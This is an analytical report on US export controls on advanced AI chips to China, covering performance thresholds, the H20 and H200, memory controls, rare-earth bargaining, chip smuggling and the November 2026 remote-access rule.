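Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which at least half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. The rule counts only operations without the shortcut, which halves the figure to 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Exporting an H100 to China therefore requires a licence whatever the chip's density.

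Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, so its TPP is 2,368. The 16-bit figure, 148 trillion, gives the same result. EvoKernel Specs' *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, a third-party database, lists the area of this generation of silicon as 814 square millimetres. Dividing the TPP by that area gives a performance density of about 2.9.

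The H20 therefore falls just inside an unrestricted cell of the table. Nvidia would have had to notify BIS if the chip's TPP had been 2,400, about 1% higher, or if its density had reached 3.2 at its actual TPP.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Interconnect | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | licence | licence |
| H800 | about 15,832 | about 19.4 | 400 GB/s | free | licence |
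| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | free | free |

The H20 uses the same silicon as the H100, with 41% fewer working cores. Disabling cores lowers the TPP but not the chip's area, so its performance density falls too. Because BIS no longer counted interconnect speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice the H800's speed.

### What the formula leaves out

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but its memory is larger (96 gigabytes versus 80) and faster (4.0 terabytes a second versus 3.35). Neither rule limited memory size or speed. The 2022 interconnect condition explicitly excluded traffic between a processor and its working memory, and the 2023 formula covers only arithmetic performance and chip area. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that Nvidia had "maxed out the specifications that are not controlled".

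Memory speed matters most in inference. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 needs at least 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights, and an H100 needs about 20.9. The arithmetic for one token takes less than half a millisecond on either chip. With a single user, the H20 can therefore generate text about 19% faster, and the H100's extra processing power goes unused.

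This simple estimate agrees with published comparisons. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) puts the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 in language-model inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* adds that the H20's delay between tokens is 25% shorter when it serves few requests at once. The advantage shrinks as simultaneous requests increase, because a chip can read the weights once for all of them but must do more arithmetic for each one. In the example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at around 45 simultaneous requests. The real crossover depends on the model and on how much memory each conversation uses.

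Tom's Hardware, by contrast, describes the H20 as 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work. The higher figure is exactly the ratio of the two chips' TPPs, so it describes peak arithmetic speed, which matters more for training. The H20 can still be used for training, however. Gupta (2024) points out that Tencent released an open-weight language model and stated in the documentation that it had trained the model on H20s.

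Whether BIS should have restricted inference chips depends on what the controls are for. The Institute for Progress, which wanted BIS to block the H20, argued that inference had become central to training and to improving models already in use. The spread of reasoning models, which use inference heavily, supports this argument. Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* presents the opposing case without fully endorsing it. In this view, the controls had always had a narrow aim, and banning inference chips would shift their target to AI use inside China, which could provoke Beijing to act erratically.

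The official record only partly fits Leicht's account. The 2023 rule concentrates on chips for training. But in 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave reasons that included military planning, autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Chinese citizens, all of which involve running finished models. A government that wants to prevent those uses has good reason to care about inference.

### Chips made outside the United States

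The US claims authority over Nvidia chips shipped from TSMC's plants in Taiwan to Shenzhen, even if they never enter the US. It does so through the foreign direct product rule, which applies because TSMC uses American technology and the chips are going to a destination the rule covers. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote new versions of the rule for AI chips and supercomputers. In 2023 it extended the AI chip version to additional countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere.

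According to Allen, the rule applies to a chip designed in China through either the American software that its designers have probably used or the American equipment in the foundry. A foundry that makes the chip anyway risks losing access to that equipment. The 2020 version of the rule had already forced Huawei's chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, out of the market for several years. The 2022 version did the same to any Chinese company that wanted a foreign foundry to make a chip above the thresholds.

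US rules also cover the designs of restricted chips. A Chinese company that has used American software to design such a chip needs a US licence to send the plans out of China. If it sends them without one, the foundry that receives them may not use them.

A foundry may not know the TPP of a customer's design, so in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave foundries a rough guide. If they know that a chip for a Chinese-owned company will have more than 50 billion transistors and use high-bandwidth memory, they should assume that it needs a licence until they have evidence otherwise. The H100's silicon has about 80 billion transistors. The guide works only if the foundry knows who the customer really is. The Congressional Research Service notes that relying on companies' "knowledge" in this way limits their liability for where their products end up.

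The rule did not stop China from designing chips with pirated software and making them domestically. To prevent that, Washington also had to control chipmaking machines and, from the end of 2024, memory.

### The memory controls of December 2024

In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. The rule again uses a density threshold, requiring a licence for any stack whose bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of area. Del Sozzo and colleagues read this as generally allowing the HBM2 standard, which is eight years old, and blocking HBM2E and everything newer.

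CSIS describes the change as a correction, because the earlier rules focused on processors and underestimated the importance of memory. Huawei's best AI chips still depended on HBM2E from Samsung. The foreign direct product rule extends the restriction to Samsung and its South Korean rival SK Hynix.

But the restriction applies only to memory sold separately. If the memory is packaged with a processor, the processor's TPP and density determine whether the chip can be sold to China. Samsung may not sell Huawei a stack of HBM3, but under the December 2024 rule Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with the same type of memory inside. The controls made it harder for China to build its own AI chips but still didn't restrict memory packaged with a processor, the gap that had made the H20 valuable.

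### Building to the line

Designers can tell from a published threshold exactly how good a chip they can sell. Nvidia already had samples when Patel and colleagues described the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, on 9 November 2023. The rule those chips complied with took effect on 17 November. AMD followed with its own chip for China, the MI308. Chinese companies also design to US thresholds, and the memory maker Changxin reportedly adjusted the specifications of its chips to stay below the 2022 limits on chipmaking.

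Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around a "cut line" to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But BIS took a year to restrict the H800 and about a year and a half to restrict the H20, which it later allowed to be sold again. Gupta calls the whole method a "whack-a-mole approach" and "deeply flawed".

Officials could instead judge each chip by what China could do with it, but exporters would dislike that. In comments on the 2022 rule, companies complained that only a few specialists could understand it and that its catch-all wording was almost impossible to apply. BIS responded with a clearer formula and a list of the products affected. Clear rules help companies obey the law, but they also make it easy to design a chip that falls just below a limit.

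Even a well-chosen threshold, if left unchanged, becomes stricter every year relative to what American companies can buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's fastest chip in 2025, the B300, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. They also found that the speed of the best chips had been doubling every 1.4 years. If that continues and the limits stay the same, the gap will be about four times as large after three more years.

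The US limit on chip performance may become pointless as Chinese chips improve. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek's researchers judged Huawei's Ascend 910C to be 60% as good as an H100. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing power. If a Chinese company can get more processing power per chip at home than Nvidia may legally offer, the limit protects Huawei from competition. It still restrains China as long as Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

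Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes two policies for setting the threshold. A "freeze-in-place" policy keeps it fixed, so the gap with the United States widens. A "sliding scale" policy raises it as Chinese chips improve, so that Nvidia keeps its customers in China and Huawei has a smaller market. Rhodium thought the Trump administration was moving towards the sliding scale. The administration later allowed sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. That decision fits Rhodium's reading and reduced the gap from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, which is what it would have been under the 2022 rule that let the H800 through.

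Neither rule limits how many permitted chips a Chinese company may buy, so a company with enough money and electricity can make up for slower chips by buying more. In effect, the threshold raises the price of computing. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that a dollar spent on B300s bought 5.16 times as much TPP as a dollar spent on H20s, and 2.57 times as much as a dollar spent on H200s. Nvidia has proposed a newer chip for China, the B30A. The Institute for Progress calculated that the B30A would exceed the thresholds more than 18 times over, and that a B30A cluster would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same processing power and memory bandwidth.

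## Chips and rare earths as bargaining tools

The Biden administration set thresholds for the AI chips China could buy and kept those limits out of trade talks. In 2025 the Trump administration began to treat permission to sell as something it could trade or charge for. It banned one Nvidia chip, allowed it again, and later approved a much faster one, asking for a share of the sales revenue with both approvals. Beijing won concessions through its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic parts. It also turned down most of the chips Washington offered.

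### The H20 ban and its reversal

In 2024 Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the H20, the chip it had designed to fit just under the 2023 limits, according to *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings think tank. Demand rose again in early 2025, when Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent wanted H20s to run DeepSeek's new models. In April the Commerce Department stopped the sales, citing national security. Newsday reports that the ban cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in the quarter to April and that the company expected to lose $8 billion in sales in the next quarter.

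Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump and his officials to change course, and in July they agreed to license the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the decision was part of a deal over Chinese exports of rare earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences. Trump defended the arrangement by calling the H20 "obsolete", although his administration had treated it as a security risk in April.

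Chinese officials then told companies not to buy the H20, citing their own security concerns. Few if any sales followed, and Nvidia stopped making the chip.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China and AMD could sell its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The announcement followed a meeting with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

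The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming denial, provided that:

- The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.
- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau come to no more than 50% of the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
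- The sales do not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.
- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, including those who log in remotely, to keep out military and other barred users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each shipment.

The performance limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which a licence becomes compulsory. Unlike the earlier tests, the rule also counts memory speed. The volume limit depends on American sales of the same product, so if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero. The rule also covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. These two conditions make it much harder for Nvidia to design another chip for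 China like the H20.

The new policy applies only to buyers in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese-owned company wants the same chips for a data centre elsewhere. ByteDance would therefore have a fair chance of approval if it sought H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but not for one in Malaysia.

The government collects its 25% as a tariff. BIS's case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, and TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the US before sending them to China. The White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) taxes them on arrival. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups and several other domestic uses. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation does not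 allow that for these chips. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this tax is charged on imports.

### How many chips Beijing let in

By May 2026 Washington had approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Brookings reports that Nvidia had still sold them none by the middle of that month, because Beijing objected. Trump, who had just met Xi, said the Chinese had not bought any "because they chose not to".

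Beijing relaxed its position slightly over the summer. In July The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, or about a million for all ten. Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run the chips.

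By early November, Beijing's restrictions on the H200 had become tighter than Washington's. About 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters for a story republished as AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and small quantities had also crossed the border through intermediaries. On the unofficial market in mainland China, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier.

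Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November. Leaks had linked him romantically to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. On 17 November his interim successor, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At the H100's launch price of about $34,000, that would be roughly 70,000 chips. She added that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" them and had no current plans to resume.

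Kress gave no reason for the decision. Beijing's restrictions may be enough to explain it, but Nvidia was also becoming more cautious in Washington. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the company announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

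### Does selling chips make China dependent?

Huang argues for selling to China because he believes it will have AI whatever Washington does. He told analysts in May 2025 that the question is whether the Chinese market "will run on American platforms". Nvidia's CUDA software makes customers reluctant to switch, and each sale to a Chinese company leaves Huawei with less revenue and fewer customers to learn from. David Sacks made much the same argument in the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the January rule on similar grounds, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia also has money at stake, and Newsday reports that the company believes it can eventually earn $50 billion from AI chips in China.

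Opponents answer that an H200 in Shenzhen can train Chinese models for years, and that Beijing will keep paying for a domestic replacement anyway, as it has since 2014. Some also expect AI to do more and more of the work of building better AI, and want the United States to have as much of the world's compute as possible while that happens. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) associates this argument with Anthropic in particular. Anthropic also competes with the developers who would use the chips.

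Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies under two policies. In one, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips abroad from the big American cloud providers. In the other, it cancels the H200 licences and stops chip smuggling and rentals.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
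|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls would therefore matter most if China's own chipmakers struggled. But each scenario changes several policies at once, so the estimates do not isolate the effect of H200 sales.

Chinese companies have mostly behaved as Huang predicted. They rushed to buy H20s in early 2025, and some paid three times the earlier price for H200s in 2026. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with American rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion. They also had reason to avoid Huawei, the main domestic alternative, because it competes with them in cloud computing and AI models.

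Chinese officials, who decide which purchases go ahead, reportedly planned in July to have companies train models on a limited number of Nvidia chips and run them on Chinese ones. Developers would get American hardware for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while Huawei and other Chinese designers would get the customers for inference. This is close to the worst outcome for the dependence argument, since China would gain compute without relying on American chips for everyday use.

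Beijing's refusal suggests that its officials share Huang's view of dependence. Paul Triolo, quoted by Brookings, thinks that large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and give Chinese developers less reason to adapt their software to local chips. Huang hoped for the same effects. But dependence gives a seller leverage only through the threat of cutting off supply, and Washington had shown Chinese buyers in April 2025 that it was willing to cut them off.

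Supporters of Huang's argument could reply that it was never tested, because Beijing might have seen less need to replace Nvidia if Washington had allowed steady sales from 2022 on. Brookings partly agrees, giving unreliable American supply as the main reason for Beijing's refusal. But it also describes how China refused in the early 2000s to license Visa and Mastercard for domestic payments, although their networks were better than China UnionPay's. China lost a World Trade Organization case in 2012 but did not license Mastercard until 2020, and Visa was still waiting in 2026. Without any American export control to provoke it, Beijing accepted a worse service for years to build a domestic competitor, and it might well have done the same with chips under a friendlier American policy.

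Sacks had his own doubts early on, saying by mid-January 2026 that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, Bloomberg Law).

The opponents were right that Beijing would continue to pursue self-reliance. The extra compute they feared has been small so far, mainly because Beijing kept most of the chips out. That could change quickly, because the H200s in Hong Kong have about as much processing power as four million H20s, and Beijing could admit many of them if its own chipmakers fell behind schedule. In June Brookings concluded that American companies had "exactly zero market share" in China's AI chip market and no prospect of recovering it, but the deliveries and orders since then suggest that Beijing is rationing American chips rather than shutting them out completely.

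### Minerals and the 2025 truce

China began its own controls in July 2023, when it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, would need licences. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals and of antimony to the United States. Neither step visibly changed American policy. BIS tightened its chip thresholds in October 2023 and issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025.

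Rare earths gave Beijing much more leverage. China mines most of the world's supply and refines over 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven of these elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the high-performance magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. A shortage could therefore stop American factories that had nothing to do with AI. If Lutnick's account is right, this pressure helped bring back H20 sales three months later.

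The next exchange began in late September 2025, when BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. On 9 October China announced its broadest rare earth controls yet. They added five elements, along with some processing equipment and battery materials. For the first time, they also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, which gave China an equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule.

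Trump and Xi agreed on a truce when they met on 30 October. Beijing suspended the October controls for a year, and Washington suspended its ownership rule for the same period. Beijing also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The October controls have the clearest recorded effect of all the Chinese measures, since they led the United States to suspend an export control it had issued only weeks before. China gave up less, as its April licensing system for the other seven elements has stayed in force.

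It is less clear whether China also used rare earths as leverage to get the H200. Trump approved the chip five weeks after the truce, and Reuters describes the approval as following trade negotiations. But Huang had also lobbied for it, and Beijing's later behaviour suggests that it did not want the chips in large numbers. If China plans to do without them, the US gains little by offering them in negotiations. When the two presidents met again in May 2026, chip controls were not a major topic, according to Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative.

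### Short extensions and new American rules

The truce was due to lapse in November 2026. On 9 November China extended the suspension of its October controls, but only until 10 January 2027, which lets Beijing use the same threat again soon. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* that both governments formalised an extension of the truce ahead of a summit in Shenzhen.

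Despite the threat, BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad on 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the summit left the dispute over AI chips and export controls unresolved. But a few days later, Beijing extended its suspension of the curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027, according to *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (Open Magazine, 2026).

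Beijing had reasons to hold back. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Chinese officials blamed the new rule on divisions within Trump's administration and therefore wanted to protect their relationship with Trump, whom she called "Xi's best option". Other analysts thought Xi had gained more than Trump from their three meetings that year, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

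American officials may still be holding back other measures for fear of retaliation. Rhodium Group expects that fear and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House to keep the United States from committing fully to either deals or strict controls. It also expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance in the meantime.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed restricting exports of its own AI technology. The commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The draft would ban some exports outright and require licences for others. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Party-run Global Times, the banned items would include the core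 technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built for national defence, core government work or critical information networks. Exporting methods for designing AI chips with stacked or closely packed components would require a licence.

The controls would apply when a Chinese company installs abroad a model containing restricted technology, but not when foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out.

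The commerce ministry said the revision was a regular part of managing technology trade and was not aimed at any particular country. It also said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, linked the draft to China's competition with Washington. It had reported in July that officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the companies' most advanced models. Both motives are plausible, but preventing misuse alone would hardly explain why the draft includes solar cells.

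The draft has not visibly changed any American decision. It would put far less pressure on Washington than the rare earth controls did, because foreigners could still use Chinese AI in the main ways they do now. Blocking those uses would also hurt Chinese developers, who have been winning customers abroad with cheap and increasingly capable models.

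## Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

Chinese AI companies appear to have used far more American computing power than the US government licensed or Chinese customs let in. Some of it came from chips smuggled into China through other countries. The rest came from data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia, whose owners had bought the chips legally and rented them remotely to Chinese customers. Smuggling has broken US law since the first AI chip controls in 2022. Renting was legal until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule began to require licences for large rentals.

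### Smuggling cases and estimates

Smuggled chips are usually first sold legally. A company in a country with looser rules orders servers, and someone then ships them to China without the licence required for re-export. The original seller may not know about the re-export, or may have deliberately avoided asking.

By 16 November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). The case against a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people concerns $2.5 billion of servers. The charges alone do not prove smuggling, and they cover only the shipments that investigators noticed.

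SemiAnalysis, a research company that tracks chip supply chains, gives a much larger estimate in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips, which draw more power. The Supermicro case would account for only about 50,000 chips, assuming that a server holds eight and costs $400,000.

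The public evidence comes from customs statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships goods to, while China records the country where they were made. Taiwan therefore counts a server that reaches China through Malaysia as an export to Malaysia, and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports that Taiwan reports to China. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. But the servers that come through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is about the price of a server full of AI chips and far more than an ordinary one costs.

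Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in the 2026 statistics, or about 220,000 chips at $400,000 a server. This is good evidence that smuggling happens on a large scale, but it doesn't establish the full estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, because the rest depends on earlier years and on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Nanos and colleagues also believe the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States. Licensed H200s take that route too, so outsiders would find it hard to separate the legal shipments from the illegal ones.

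### Why the law covered sales but not rentals

A company in Shenzhen that rents chips in Malaysia receives none of the goods, software or technology that export controls cover. It sends its data and programs to the data centre and gets back a trained model or answers. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity in this way, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Both decisions predate the AI chip controls. Once those controls took effect, a Malaysian company needed a licence to ship even one H100 to ByteDance in China, but it could rent ByteDance any number of H100s in Malaysia without a licence.

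Chinese companies made heavy use of computing rented abroad. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through a data centre in Indonesia. Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwells through Datasection, a Japanese provider.

Alibaba and ByteDance have also used data centres in Southeast Asia, but public information about the two companies is less exact. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* about the AI diffusion rule, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance was a top customer of the American cloud providers Oracle and Google. In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal described giant data centres in Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, as a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh (2026) summarises that article in *AI* and objects to its tone,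 arguing that the US government had mostly chosen this system, and for good reasons.

If the aim is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, renting chips to them serves it better than selling, because Washington can end a rental but cannot recall a chip already in China. However, a company keeps any model it has trained on rented chips, even if its access is later cut off.

Members of Congress tried to change the law before BIS did. Their bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would treat some kinds of remote access as exports. It had gone to the Senate when Introl wrote about it, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation in December 2026.

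### The dispute over foreign subsidiaries

Some Chinese companies also used subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere to buy chips directly. BIS had required a licence for such sales since November 2023, because its test is based on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. In spring 2026, officials in Washington began arguing over whether that requirement was still in force.

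Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) traces the doubt back to the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which moved the licence requirement for certain chips from one section of the regulations to another. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it issued no formal replacement. Compliance staff at distributors and assemblers then asked whether the older requirement, now part of the unenforced rule, had been suspended as well.

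On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that nothing now stopped Chinese companies from getting the most advanced AI chips. Two days later, BIS published guidance stating that sellers still needed a licence for any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer was based. BIS maintained that it had enforced this requirement continuously since 2023. Bloomberg reported that week that officials disagreed about whether the administration had left a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

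Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* relays a claim that foreign subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. If that is right, this route could rival smuggling in size. Who is to blame depends on whether the requirement lapsed. If it never did, the sellers broke the law and BIS can still penalise them, but if it did, they took advantage of the government's own drafting. The text of the 2023 test favours BIS, though Morrison Foerster's client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a real lack of clarity since May 2025 about which parts of the diffusion rule remained valid. The November rule formally rescinded most of that rule.

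### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how slowly enforcement can move. American officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would have been illegal. It has also been scrutinised for supplying computing power to Chinese customers, which was generally allowed until November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026).

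According to the official timeline from the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

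Press reports also allege interference in the Commerce Department's Megaspeed inquiry. According to a New York Times article summarised in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, unnamed officials said that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Rhodium Group refers to reports that Commerce then paused its inquiry and held up an Entity List designation for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

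Nvidia's board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after he resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Nvidia said senior US officials had given the board information that left it confident he posed no national security risk. Its investigation continues, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer, a new post. Critics questioned the decision because inquiries were still open and Trump had taken credit for it (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

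Within hours of the reinstatement, and 17 months after the inspection, Commerce moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its reputation.

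The leaks increased the pressure on Commerce, which was already working on the remote access rule. Four days before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that work on it was nearly complete. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

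### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires anyone who exports or transfers restricted AI chips to have a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent. The same requirement applies for companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 20 in all. The document does not declare that renting out chips is an export.

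A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in the US rules, added up over all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese customers with 757 H100s without a licence, but not 758. That is about 95 servers, with some $26 million worth of chips at the H100's launch price. The number depends on the chip:

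| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,068 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B300 | about 55,900 | about 215 |

The rentals that made the news were well above this limit. Even if a Blackwell were no faster than an H100, the 2,300 that INF Tech rented in Indonesia would come to about 36 million, three times the limit. The limit is tiny for a company that wants to train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips.

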